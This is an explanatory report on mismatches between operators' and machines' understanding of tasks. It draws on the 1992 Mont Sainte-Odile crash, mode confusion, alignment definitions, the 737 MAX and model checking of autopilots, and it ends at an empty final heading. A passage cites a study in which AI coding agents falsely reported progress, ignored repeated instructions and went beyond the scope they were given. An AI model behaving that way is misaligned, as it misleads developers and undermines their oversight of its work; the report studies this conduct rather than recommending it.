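# Human-computer dissonance: how different understandings of a task create risk

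## What it means for a person and a computer to understand a task differently

When a person gives a task to a computer or shares one with it, the two can differ on what the task is, what state it is in, or what would count as doing it. Human factors researchers (who study how people work with machines), safety engineers, cognitive scientists and AI alignment researchers have all written about such differences, mostly under separate names. "Human-computer dissonance" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Most of these differences are trivial, and somebody notices them. In one well-documented case, the 1992 crash of an airliner in eastern France, nobody seems to have noticed the difference in time.

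### The crash near Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, was descending through cloud in the dark towards runway 05 at Strasbourg. It hit a wooded mountain called La Bloss, near Mont Sainte-Odile, 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The fullest account is the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), produced by a commission that investigated for almost two years.

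The approach required a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which the captain had correctly calculated a few minutes earlier from the 5.5 per cent slope printed on his chart. At a ground speed of about 137 knots, an aircraft following that angle would descend about 800 feet a minute. Flight 148 instead settled at 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast, and kept descending at that rate until it hit the ground just under a minute after the descent began.

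The A320's autopilot had two modes for commanding a descent. In flight path angle mode, the pilot set an angle in degrees, and in vertical speed mode, a rate in feet per minute. The same knob set both values and the same small window displayed them, while a separate button switched modes. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's study of the crash, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", because the window showed rates in hundreds of feet. Letters near the digits identified the mode, but the digits were three times their size. A pilot who entered two threes could therefore be commanding a gentle approach or a steep descent, and the decimal point was most of the visible difference.

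The commission concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode. It could not establish why the pilots had commanded 3,300 feet a minute, if they had. Nothing on board recorded what the panel displayed, and fire had destroyed the tape of the main flight data recorder. So the investigators drew a tree of every cause they could think of, removed those that didn't fit the surviving data, and kept three hypotheses.

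One explanation is mode confusion, in which the crew believed the autopilot was in angle mode. They might have forgotten to switch modes, or forgotten that the heading mode they had been using to follow the controller's turns was paired with vertical speed. They might also have pressed the wrong button, since an identical one, for showing altitude in metres, was right beside the knob. The commission called mode confusion "quite probable". It gave the same rating to a slip without mode confusion, in which the captain meant to stay in vertical speed mode and set 33 because 3.3 was the number from his briefing. It thought an equipment fault, in the mode button or in the transmission of the value from the panel to the autopilot computer, was very improbable but could not rule it out. The FAA writes on its page that the investigators called the mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than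 the commission's wording.

On any of the three hypotheses, the crew expected one descent and the autopilot flew another. Radar guidance had left the aircraft to the left of its approach track, and both pilots were busy for the last minute getting it back. The needle of the vertical speed indicator went to the end of its scale, at 2,000 feet a minute, and turned amber. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the aircraft was flying too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking himself why the speed was rising. The flight director, a pair of crossed bars that guides the pilot along the commanded path, was centred because the aircraft was following its command exactly, but pilots take centred bars to mean that all is well. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity alarm, which French rules did not then require, and the commission did not go so far as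 to conclude that one would have prevented the crash.

### Representations, models and modes

An agent's *task representation* is its understanding of a task's goal, present state, available actions and criteria for success. For a computer, this means only the settings and rules that determine what it does next, not beliefs. If mode confusion is the right explanation, the crew's representation contained a descent path sloping at 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot's contained a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. Their criteria for success also differed. Nine miles from the radio beacon, the aircraft was already about 550 feet below the minimum height for that point, so the approach was failing by any pilot's standard, but the autopilot was meeting its target. A *gap*, or mismatch, is a difference between a person's and a computer's representations of the same task that can lead them to different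 actions or different verdicts on success.

An *operator* is the person who uses or supervises a system, and a *mental model* is the operator's working picture of how the system behaves and what it is doing now. *Cognitive Mismatches in the Cockpit*, a paper on the failure of safety-critical systems, includes the pilots themselves, the aircraft's computers and air traffic control in the mental model needed in aviation. Pilots cannot watch every instrument all the time, so they rely on the model to fill in what the machine is doing between glances. Investigators at the Ministry of Transport and Tourism described this as a compromise between two dangers, since an operator who trusts the system too much misses what is really happening and one who trusts it too little is overwhelmed by checks.

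Good mental models take time to build. The commission cited an estimate by the French researcher René Amalberti that pilots need some 800 hours on a new-generation aircraft before they have a clear idea of how much they know about it. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The commission also wrote that mental models, once formed, are at times "spectacularly resistant to discordant signals", which may be why an amber needle at the end of its scale made so little impression on the pilots.

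A *mode* is a state of a system that determines how it interprets an input. Modes let a designer fit many functions into a few controls, but an operator who has lost track of the mode will get the wrong result even when pressing the key they intended. This problem is much older than the A320 and is common outside aviation, as when someone types a password with caps lock on. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) examined mode errors in everyday devices because researchers had concentrated so heavily on cockpits.

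An *automation surprise* is an action by an automated system that its operator did not expect. It is more dangerous when the operator doesn't notice it, because they then have no reason to correct it. The captain of Flight 148 noticed one on 4 December 1991, less than seven weeks before the crash near Strasbourg. Another A320 he was flying was levelling off under autopilot when its rate of descent grew to 5,000 feet a minute, and he overrode the autopilot and levelled the aircraft by hand. The airline and the manufacturer investigated but could suggest only two possible causes, wind shear or his own use of the airbrakes. The episode troubled him, and on the day of the accident he invited a colleague to the flight deck to discuss it. The cockpit recording from the accident flight contains no clear sign that either pilot was surprised.

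### Hazard and risk

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, in this case an unnoticed steep descent towards high ground. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, and *likelihood* is how probable it is. *Risk* combines severity and likelihood, though formal definitions differ in how they combine them.

The severity is clear, but the investigators had much more trouble estimating likelihood. They had a rough rate for the equipment fault, which the commission thought least likely to have caused the crash. By the end of 1992 the world's A320s had flown 1.4 million hours, and investigators had identified only one panel that corrupted the pilot's setting, which it did three times in September 1992. They had no rate for confusion between the two descent modes. They found at least two very similar incidents, in different countries, that were unknown to the certification authorities, the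 manufacturers and other airlines. One airline had already forbidden its crews to use angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training. Pilots who catch their own mistake have little reason to report it, so the commission warned that any frequency calculated from such reports would be too low.

*Can dissonance engineering improve risk analysis of human-machine systems?* (Vanderhaegen and Carsten, 2017) includes a table of risks by frequency and consequence. In it, a catastrophic outcome is acceptable only if its frequency is "incredible", the lowest of four grades, while a minor outcome is acceptable at every grade except "probable". Vanderhaegen and Carsten warn that an event that looked incredible when a system was new can become probable after some years of use.

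### Norman's three models

A crew can have a wrong model of a machine even when every part of it works. In the 1980s the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman explained how this happens by distinguishing the design model, the user's model and the system image. The design model is the designer's conception of how the system works, and the user's model is the conception the user forms. The system image is everything about the system that the user can encounter, such as its controls, displays, manuals and visible behaviour. Designers rarely talk to users, so their conception reaches users only through the system image. If that image is misleading, users will form a mistaken model in good faith.

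The A320's designers paired heading with vertical speed, and track over the ground with flight path angle, so that one button switched between the two pairs. They put that button in the centre of the panel to symbolise the meeting of the horizontal and vertical planes. The scheme was coherent, and a pilot who had absorbed it would think of the mode before the number.

The panel's design did little to help pilots learn this. The knob that set the value was well to the right of the mode button, and a pilot could turn and pull it to start a descent without going near the button. The commission observed that people under time pressure keep the actions that produce the result and drop the preliminary ones. Here the preliminary action was choosing the mode. The manufacturer also taught pilots to confirm every selection on the main flight display instead of trusting the panel. That worked for heading,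 altitude and speed, but the display did not show the selected rate or angle of descent, so the pilots could not use it to confirm the value that mattered on this flight. They could still read the name of the active mode there if they looked for it.

The commission wrote that it could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the controls and the accident. Flight International reported that a criminal court later acquitted Bernard Ziegler, Airbus's former chief engineer, of charges over the aircraft's design. However, the window changed after the crash and now shows a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300". In Norman's terms, this repaired only the system image, because both modes remain and the designers' scheme is unchanged.

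For this report, Norman's distinction also needs to include the machine's actual behaviour. If the panel had corrupted the captain's setting while passing it to the autopilot, the designer's and user's models could have agreed completely and both been wrong.

### Where the word "dissonance" comes from

In psychology, "dissonance" first meant a conflict between two things that the same person knows or believes. The American psychologist Leon Festinger used it this way in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). People find the conflict uncomfortable and try to reduce it, either by changing their minds or in other ways. Vanderhaegen and Carsten give the example of a worker who reaches into a rotary press while it runs at high speed and hears from its designer that this is very dangerous. He can reply that nobody has proved it, agree that it is dangerous but say he likes taking risks, decide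 that the odds are one in a billion, or stop reaching into the press.

Georges-Yves Kervern, a French writer on risk, worked in cindynics, the study of danger in organisations. By Vanderhaegen and Carsten's account, he described dissonance in 1995 as an incoherence between people or groups, rather than a conflict within one person. Flight 148 had this kind of dissonance as well. The crew had planned an instrument approach to runway 23 followed by a visual circuit to runway 05, while the Strasbourg controller expected them to fly straight in to 05. Neither side knew the other had a different plan until the aircraft was nearly overhead. Resolving the difference led to the late change of approach and the radar guidance, and so to the crowded last minute.

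Frédéric Vanderhaegen, who studies human-machine systems, extended the idea of dissonance to machines. *Dissonance Engineering* (Vanderhaegen, 2014) treats what people know about a system as a set of rules of the form "if this, do that", and describes a program that searches the set for rules that clash. His example is a car's cruise control. A driver whose tyres lose their grip on a wet road should neither brake nor accelerate. But drivers switch the cruise control off by braking, and when water on the road slows the car below its set speed, the cruise control accelerates by itself. Vanderhaegen showed these clashes to ten people who regularly used such a system, and all ten agreed that they were real. He collected their opinions about the rules and didn't observe anyone driving, so the result doesn't show how often drivers get into trouble this way. The rules clash even though each is sensible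 on its own, and no one has to believe anything false for this to happen.

Vanderhaegen and Carsten later gave a more general account, in which dissonance can arise when the machine has no grasp of what the person intends, or when the person does not sufficiently understand what the machine is trying to do. They also propose a taxonomy of dissonances and keep Festinger's idea that a person feels discomfort when two of his beliefs conflict. That idea does not apply well to people working with machines, because an autopilot feels no discomfort and neither does a crew that has not noticed the conflict. Had the pilots of Flight 148 been uneasy about their rate of descent, they would probably have looked at it. "Gap" and "mismatch" are therefore safer words for the difference itself, and "dissonance" is best kept for Vanderhaegen's usage, a conflict between pieces of knowledge, whoever or whatever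 holds them. Some recent papers also use the terms "relational" and "ontological" dissonance, but they are about how people regard conversational AI.

The Strasbourg case raises three questions. No pilot's understanding of an autopilot matches the software exactly, and most of the differences will never matter, so which of them should count as a gap? Other crews had confused the same two modes without crashing, so how does a gap lead to failure on one flight and not on another? And when the possible harm is this severe and its likelihood is unknown, how soon should somebody close the gap, and how much should they be willing to spend on it?

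## Which differences count as a gap

Every operator's picture of a machine is incomplete, so if every omission counted as a gap, everyone who uses a computer would have one. The working definition excludes most harmless omissions, but it is still too loose. It doesn't specify whose wishes determine success, and it includes disagreements in which nobody has misunderstood anything.

### The definition with its places filled

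A stricter definition involves six things: a person, a system, a task, one aspect of that task, what the person wants, and what is true. The person and the system have a gap in that aspect when two conditions hold. First, their representations of it differ in a way that could lead them to act differently or judge success differently, in circumstances that could realistically arise during the task. Second, at least one representation is wrong or incomplete about what the person wants or what is true, so that correct information would remove the difference if it arrived in time and in a usable form.

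If mode confusion explains the crash near Strasbourg, the person is the captain, the system is the autopilot, the task is the descent to runway 05, and the aspect is the meaning of two digits in a window. The captain wanted a slope of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was descending at 3,300 feet a minute. A colleague would have closed the gap by reading him the name of the active mode. An engineer who knew the panel by heart would have had no gap with the same autopilot in the same state, so a mismatch depends on the person as well as the machine.

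People's instructions often don't match what they want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these instructions from the intentions behind them. The study covers 20,574 recorded sessions in which software developers worked with AI coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands on request. In one episode, a developer asked for pagination and meant numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls without end, which the word can also mean. Among the episodes in which an agent misread what the developer wanted, 44 per cent began with a request that left out something important. Developers also change direction when they see what an agent produces, and until they have decided what they want, there is no settled intention for the agent to misread.

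Ignorance alone is not a gap either. In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) define mode confusion strictly, starting from the principle that a machine should never surprise its user. The machine must do what the user's mental model prescribes, "no less and no more". After someone dials a number, for instance, a telephone must give either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and it must not start ringing itself. But if a user knows that he doesn't know exactly when a machine will react, a reaction at any time within the limits he expects fits his model, so there is no mismatch.

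Bredereke and Lankenau compare the user's mental model only with what the user can perceive, and only in the part that matters for safety. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* illustrates the first restriction by distinguishing a wall getting close from the user seeing it get close. This restriction suits a definition of confusion, because confusion happens to a user. But a gap can lie entirely outside what the user perceives, and hitting a wall is just as harmful when the user hasn't seen it.

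### What can differ, and who is mistaken

The most obvious gap is a difference in goals. Vanderhaegen and Carsten point out that an automated car may hold one speed while the person in it would prefer another.

Two parties can also agree on the goal but differ in their concepts. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025), in *Alignment Games*, imagine someone who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The requester wants less text and bolder shapes. The system produces bright colours and cartoons, which is also a reasonable interpretation of the request.

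A third difference is over the present state of the work. Coding agents sometimes misread the project they are working on, and Tang and colleagues found this in about 12 per cent of the 16,118 episodes they extracted from the agents' sessions. A developer and an agent may also differ over the permitted scope, as when the developer asks for a correction to one function and the agent rewrites the file around it. Agents went beyond the stated scope in 10 per cent of episodes. Finally, the two may differ over the test of success, since an agent may treat a job as finished once the code exists, before it has passed the tests the developer requires.

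These percentages overlap because one episode could carry several labels. They cover only breakdowns that a developer complained about in the conversation, so a breakdown was not counted if the developer silently deleted and rewrote the agent's work. False reports of progress, which appeared in 23 per cent of episodes, are ambiguous evidence. An agent that reports success too early may be applying a laxer test than the developer's, or applying the same test and misreporting the result, and the conversation log will not always show which.

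The mistake can be on either side in any of these aspects. Vanderhaegen and Carsten describe both cases in partly automated cars. A driver may trust the car in a situation it can't handle, which they suspect happened in a fatal Tesla crash at an intersection in Florida, or trust it too little and seize the wheel halfway through a manoeuvre that the car would have completed safely. The car's software may also respond wrongly to the driver. For example, it may hand more of the driving back to him because the sensors detect fading road markings, just when he wants more help so that he can watch a film.

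A person and a machine can also both be wrong about the world. They have a gap only if they are wrong in different ways, and adopting either one's view would not make them safe. Suppose a driver and a navigation system both represent a bridge as open on the morning after a flood carried it away. The route is as dangerous as any gap could make it, but finding the error requires checking the bridge itself, because the two representations match.

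### Agreement can hide a gap

Psychologists usually measure disagreement by comparing people's judgments. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dimensions of Disagreement* that people can also disagree in how they represent the things they are judging. They call a difference in judgments *divergence* and a difference in representations *misalignment*, a word AI researchers usually use more broadly. Divergence can be as simple as the distance between two probabilities. If Galileo assigns probability P_G to the sun being the centre of the universe and Pope Urban VIII assigns it P_U, their divergence is |P_G − P_U|. To measure misalignment, researchers typically ask each party how similar various pairs of things are and compare the two patterns of answers.

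People can understand something differently and still reach the same conclusions, or appear to understand it the same way and reach different ones. Early sun-centred and earth-centred astronomy gave nearly the same predictions of the planets' positions in the sky, so anyone who compared only those predictions would have concluded that Galileo and the Pope agreed. In the opposite case, two people both believe that scientific research produces vaccines, but one of them distrusts scientists, so they disagree about whether vaccination should be compulsory. Their understanding looks the same only because nobody measured their trust in scientists. Oktar and colleagues add that complete measurement would eliminate the second case, provided that the two people also reason alike, but would not eliminate the first.

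A gap is a misalignment that can produce divergence but may not have done so yet. Bredereke and Lankenau give the example of a machine with two inputs, a and b. The real machine has four modes, but the user's mental model has only three. Repeating input a takes both through the same cycle of three modes, with outputs x, y and z, so the machine does what the user expects however many times they press a. But if the user presses b in the second mode, the real machine enters the fourth mode, which the user doesn't know about, while the user's model moves to the third.

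| Input | Output of the machine | Output the user expects |
|---|---|---|
| a | x | x |
| b | y | y |
| a | z | z |
| a | z | x |

The machine and the model diverge at the second input, but the user cannot notice until the fourth, two steps after the cause. A long record of smooth operation is therefore weak evidence against a gap if the operator has only ever done the equivalent of pressing *a*. Oktar and colleagues make a similar point about astronomy. Stars look the same size all year, which fitted both theories, but observations of Venus could distinguish them.

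Many misalignments never matter. Oktar and colleagues mention the old puzzle of two people whose inner experiences of colour differ. As long as both find red more like purple than like green, they can talk about colours and work together without trouble. Subramonyam and colleagues call two collaborators' understanding "task-sufficient" when the remaining differences don't affect what they are doing together. The size of a difference is a poor guide to whether it matters. A small disagreement about one safety requirement can change everything the collaborators produce, even if a much larger one about background associations has no effect.

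When a person and a machine understand a task differently but both succeed, the difference counts as a gap only if the task could bring circumstances that would make them diverge. It counts even if those circumstances happened not to arise. Deciding which circumstances a task could bring takes judgment, and designers who judge too narrowly will classify real gaps as harmless.

### Vanderhaegen and Carsten's baselines

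Vanderhaegen and Carsten sort dissonances differently, by the *baseline of prescription*, their term for what a system ought to do or believe. Engineers usually define an error as a conflict between what a system does and what it ought to do, which assumes that there is one correct baseline. Vanderhaegen and Carsten wanted to include cases where the baseline is missing or wrong, or where there is more than one.

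| Baseline | What Vanderhaegen and Carsten place there |
|---|---|
| None | Lack of knowledge: nothing prescribes what to do, so the system proceeds by trial and error |
| Erroneous | Serendipity: an unexpected discovery shows that the original goal or expectation was wrong |
| One | Experts who don't hear a working alarm; tasks wrongly divided between person and machine; organisational change; conflicts of learning and of emotion |
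| Several | Automation surprise; hard choices between alternatives; removal of a safety barrier; competition; differing perceptions or meanings; new uses for old controls |

They place automation surprise in the category of several baselines, as a conflict of intention between an automated system and its user, and name lack of transparency as one cause. If the mode-confusion hypothesis about the crash of Flight 148 near Strasbourg is right, one baseline was the captain's intended descent angle and the other was the descent rate set in the autopilot. Unlike a surprise, which is an event, a gap is an ongoing condition. The user in the two-button example has a gap for two steps before any surprise, and the crew of Flight 148 may have had one until impact without ever being surprised.

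The same accident also belongs in the row for a single baseline, since both pilots would have agreed that the amber needle called for attention. The categories therefore describe parts of an event rather than whole accidents. The taxonomy also covers more than gaps in understanding. For example, a driver may discover that he can use the plus and minus buttons of the cruise control instead of the accelerator and the brake. Vanderhaegen and Carsten count this as a dissonance because he has found a use that the buttons weren't meant for, which reduces pedal work but could slow emergency braking. Yet he may know exactly what the buttons do. The row for an erroneous baseline, however, is too narrow. Its only entry is a lucky discovery, although a wrong expectation shared by person and machine, like the one about the bridge, can be fatal.

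### Malfunctions, disputes and other aims

A difference counts as a gap only if correct information would remove it, which excludes some troubles that look like gaps, such as malfunctions. If a car's brakes fail and the driver knows it, his understanding of the situation may match the computer's completely, and more information won't stop the car. Tang and colleagues put 18 per cent of episodes in a category for code with faulty logic or syntax, and in these the agent may have understood the request correctly. A malfunction can still cause a gap. A fault in the A320's panel, for example, would have left the captain wrong about what his aircraft was doing.

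A dispute over values is another kind of difference. Vanderhaegen and Carsten discuss a French trial of a device that holds cars to the speed limit. Drivers who enjoyed danger saw it as a constraint, while prudent drivers associated it with safety and peace of mind. Nothing suggests that either group misunderstood the device. More explanation would probably not have reconciled the first group to it, though experience with such a device may help. In British trials, participants' average intention to speed fell from −0.90 beforehand to −1.28 after four months with a limiter they could override, on a scale where negative numbers mean an intention to comply. A speed limiter can't discuss a disagreement, so whether there is a gap depends on what its designers would do if they learned what the driver wants. If they would change the setting, there was a gap between the driver and the machine, but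 if they would refuse, the driver's dispute is with the designers.

The hardest case to separate is a system that understands the request but pursues something else. Broken rules were the most common complaint in the coding sessions, at 38 per cent of episodes. Agents ignored instructions such as marking a task done only after explicit approval, sometimes even after the developer had repeated them. Tang and colleagues attribute 74 per cent of these episodes to a failure to follow instructions, rather than to causes such as an unclear request. If repeating a rule doesn't change what an agent does, missing information is unlikely to be the cause. However, the labels for causes are among the least reliable in the study. Two human annotators agreed on the cause in only 65 per cent of a sample, and the language model that labelled the full set matched their final answer in 72 per cent.

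### Intent alignment

The AI researcher Paul Christiano built a definition around this distinction. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He called this property *intent alignment* in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). His stereotype of a misaligned system wants to ensure a supply of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Such a system might know exactly what people want, so explaining it again would be useless.

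The definition concerns motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned. Philosophers would say that it is trying to do what the operator wants *de dicto*, because it aims to do whatever the operator wants but is wrong about what that is. On a *de re* reading, it would have to be trying to get oranges. There is therefore a gap between the assistant and the operator, but no failure of intent alignment. If the assistant knew about the oranges and bought apples for its own purposes, there would be a failure of intent alignment but no gap.

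Christiano drew the line there because he thought mistakes about a person's wishes were much less urgent than wrong motives and would probably need different techniques. Critics object that "trying" can excuse too much. Suppose a designer writes a fixed procedure for inferring what a user wants, and it works well except that it misses one thing the user finds abhorrent. It is hard to say how bad such an error could get before it would be wrong to say the system "was trying to do what she wanted". Christiano concedes the definition is imprecise. He doesn't think anyone can infer a system's motives from the objective its developers trained it on, since evolution optimised human beings for reproduction and most of them want other things.

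He also allows that the question may have no meaning for very simple systems. An assistant that can't recognise its operator or communicate with him may be neither aligned nor misaligned. A thermostat is similarly simple, with a setting, a sensor and a rule that turns the heating on when the sensor reads below the setting. It understands nothing, but there can still be a gap between a person and a thermostat. Someone who comes home to a cold house and turns the dial to 28 degrees to reach 20 sooner believes that a higher setting produces heat faster. With an ordinary on-off thermostat, the house warms at the same rate and the heating stays on until it reaches 28.

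Subramonyam and colleagues offer a way to describe such cases without assuming that the machine has a mind. They define a collaborator's *frame* for a task as the attributes that count as relevant, their values, the relations and constraints among them, what to optimise, how much each thing matters and the wider context that organises the rest. Two frames can differ in any of these components. Describing a person's frame makes a claim about their psychology, whereas an AI system's frame is only an "operational representation" of how it is currently interpreting the task. They do not assume that this representation reveals the model's inner state or that the system has concepts like a person's.

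They had generative AI in mind, but the reading also applies to a thermostat, whose frame has one attribute, temperature at the sensor, and one preferred value. The danger is that this reading has no natural limit, since one could ascribe a frame even to a sticking door. A sensible limit is to ascribe only what helps predict what the device will do next.

### Was the Boeing 737 MAX software aligned?

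Most of these distinctions arise in one argument about the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. *Boeing 737 MAX* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) gives the death tolls as 189 and 157. In online discussions of AI safety, some people have since presented MCAS as an aligned system that killed people.

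Their argument starts from Christiano's definition, on which alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not what happens. MCAS's designers wanted software that would lower the nose when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, partly so that the MAX would handle like the older 737s that pilots knew. On both flights, the software received a false reading of too steep an angle and lowered the nose, as it was designed to do. By that definition, an aligned system killed 346 people, so alignment is not enough for safety.

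Some opponents reply that MCAS wasn't an AI. The argument's defenders answer that Boeing could have implemented the same function with a neural network. That is true, but it doesn't address Christiano's reservation about very simple systems. A network that turned one angle into one command could no more recognise a pilot than MCAS could, and it would be just as doubtful whether it was "trying" to do anything.

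Others include the sensor in the system. Under that definition, the system did not do what its designers intended, so it was not aligned. Defenders accept this and point out that MCAS, taken alone, still issued the fatal command. Both sides are right about the system they have in mind, but they disagree about which system the definition should cover.

A stronger objection is that the designers, if asked, would not have wanted the software to act on false data. This is the *de re* reading again. Defenders reply that it replaces "trying to do what people want" with "actually doing what people want", which is closer to what people mean by safety. This reply holds if they keep to Christiano's definition, but then the conclusion that the software is aligned establishes very little. A car that goes where its driver steers it and kills a pedestrian is aligned in the same sense, as is nearly every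 dangerous machine that works as built.

Two of the premises are weaker than this exchange suggests. Defenders say the designers weren't exactly at fault, because the software met an unlikely situation, but Larcker and Tayan describe organisational, leadership and cultural breakdowns that contributed to the aircraft's failure, which sounds much less like bad luck. The more serious weakness is that the argument treats the designers as the operator. Christiano defined alignment with an *operator*, and the operators here were the pilots, who wanted the nose up. There were gaps in both directions between the pilots and MCAS, because the software had the wrong angle of attack and the crews lacked training on a system whose behaviour they needed to predict.

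Another interpretation of the case is that MCAS failed to yield to the pilots. When they pulled the nose up, MCAS repeatedly pushed it down again, whereas a car's cruise control disengages as soon as the driver brakes. AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The parallel with MCAS is loose, because the definition concerns programmers and MCAS would not have resisted a software update. But this interpretation doesn't depend on what the software was "trying" to do. It also suggests a different repair from better sensors, which is to let the pilot's correction prevail even when the sensors are wrong.

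A gap can also open when automation yields control to a person and people don't notice. In 1994 the captain of an Aeroflot Airbus A310 let his teenage son sit at the controls over Siberia. The boy's pressure on the control wheel disconnected the part of the autopilot that controlled the aircraft's bank, as the designers had intended. A light indicated the change, but no alarm sounded, and pilots used to Soviet aircraft expected one. The crew understood what had happened too late to save the aircraft.

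## Finding a gap by comparing the operator's model with the machine's

Investigators often discover a gap only after an accident. A designer can find one earlier by writing down how the machine behaves and how its operator thinks it behaves, then having a computer run the same sequences of inputs through both descriptions until the results differ. The method suits machines with a modest number of modes, such as autopilots.

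### Running two models side by side

The analyst first describes the machine as a *state machine*, a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each input. A lamp with one button has two states, on and off, and each press swaps them. Inputs include the operator's actions and events such as an aircraft nearing a set altitude. The analyst then writes the operator's mental model in the same form. This second model is usually smaller, because a useful mental model leaves out whatever the operator doesn't need. Finally, the analyst sets a condition of agreement, which defines the states of the two models that count as matching.

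When the machine is in state s and the mental model is in state q, an input a takes them to δ(s, a) and ε(q, a), where δ is the machine's rule and ε is the mental model's. The search starts from the pair of initial states (s₀, q₀), applies every possible input, and records each new pair. It then does the same from each new pair until no more appear. If a pair breaks the condition of agreement, the program prints the sequence of inputs that led to it. A machine with m states and a mental model with n states can form at most m × n pairs, so the search always ends.

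The two-button machine described earlier and its user's model form at most 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Comparing their modes shows an analyst what causes the problem, while comparing their outputs shows only when a user could first notice it.

### An MD-88 that climbed past its altitude

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's capture function, so the aircraft should have levelled off there. At 4,000 feet he switched to a climb mode that holds airspeed. Three seconds later, the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to switch automatically to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly.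 This change of mode disarmed the capture function.

A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode. Capture was disarmed, so nothing was left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed its altitude. He intervened, and it levelled off about 500 feet too high. According to Rushby, the only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable in this way was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from one window of a display.

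Rushby's model of the machine has two variables. One is the climb mode, which can be vertical speed, airspeed, levelling-off or altitude hold, and the other is whether capture is armed. The mental model has a single variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the set altitude. Pressing the capture button switches this expectation on or off, and reaching the altitude clears it. Getting near the altitude has no effect on it, because this pilot thinks of capture as something that lasts until the aircraft arrives. The two models agree when

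pilot expects a stop = (capture is armed, or the mode is levelling-off).

Rushby ran the models through Murφ, a *model checker*, which is a program that explores every reachable state. In 0.24 seconds it found a three-step violation: the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. These steps match the simulator incident, leaving out its irrelevant details.

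Leveson and Palmer had analysed the incident by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold. Rushby made that change to his model and searched again. The search found a case in which the pilot armed capture and then pressed altitude hold during the climb. In the repaired version, this cancelled the capture, but the pilot still expected it. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this problem, although they had warned that their repair might disrupt other behaviour. Rushby changed altitude hold so that it suspended capture instead of cancelling it.

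The next search found a case in which the pilot pressed the capture button again during the levelling-off, meaning to cancel it. This disarmed capture, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the search then finished without finding an error. It covered seven states, four with capture armed and three with it disarmed, since the levelling-off mode no longer occurred in the disarmed case.

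Rushby made all these changes to a model, and he writes that he has no idea whether it accurately represents the real autopilot. His last repair also gave the imaginary pilot knowledge he should not have had. The rule for the capture button updates the machine's model and the pilot's mental model together, so when Rushby disabled the button during the levelling-off, the pilot also stopped expecting it to work then. But this pilot's mental model contains no levelling-off mode. A real pilot with the same mental model would press the button and wrongly believe that he had cancelled the capture.

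Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's expectation at any moment. He gave the aircraft a light that was on whenever capture was armed, had the pilot consult it before every action, and required the models to agree only immediately after the pilot acted. The search found no errors. However, this check would miss a pilot who wrongly believes that capture is armed, and therefore does nothing and flies past the altitude, because it compares the models only after the pilot acts. Rushby mentions another check, which tests whether the autopilot is in altitude hold when the pilot expects it to be, but it passes only if the pilot never misremembers.

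Designers more commonly put test pilots in a simulator. A test pilot is a much better stand-in for an airline pilot than a single true-or-false variable, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues that searching all of a simplified model generally finds more problems than testing part of the real system. His evidence comes from hardware and communication protocols, where no one has to guess what a person is thinking, so he recommends the method as an addition to experiments with pilots.

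### When an operator's model is good enough

A mental model can leave out much of a machine and still be adequate. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann set out the conditions in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). They begin with the task, which determines which machine states the operator must be able to tell apart. If the difference between two internal states doesn't matter to the task, the operator can treat them as one. Degani and Heymann then combine the machine with the operator's model, much as Rushby does, and require that three kinds of combined state never occur.

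- In an *error state*, the operator's model places the machine in one condition when it is in another, and the task depends on the difference.
- In a *blocking state*, the machine can make a change that the operator's model doesn't contain. An example is a car door that locks itself when the car moves off, with a passenger who doesn't know that it can.
- In an *augmenting state*, the operator's model contains a change that the machine cannot make.

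Turning the wheel put the captain in an error state, because he still expected the aircraft to stop at 5,000 feet. The capture button in Rushby's final design creates an augmenting state for a pilot who doesn't know about the levelling-off mode. Once the pilot presses the button and believes it worked, he is in an error state as well.

Researchers can use the same reasoning to compute an adequate model instead of guessing one. For suitable machines, an algorithm can merge the states that an operator doesn't need to tell apart, and an instructor can teach the resulting model. Rushby suggests using the size of such a model to test the design. If even the simplest adequate model has many states, the machine may be too complicated for people to operate reliably.

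### Cruise control on a wet road

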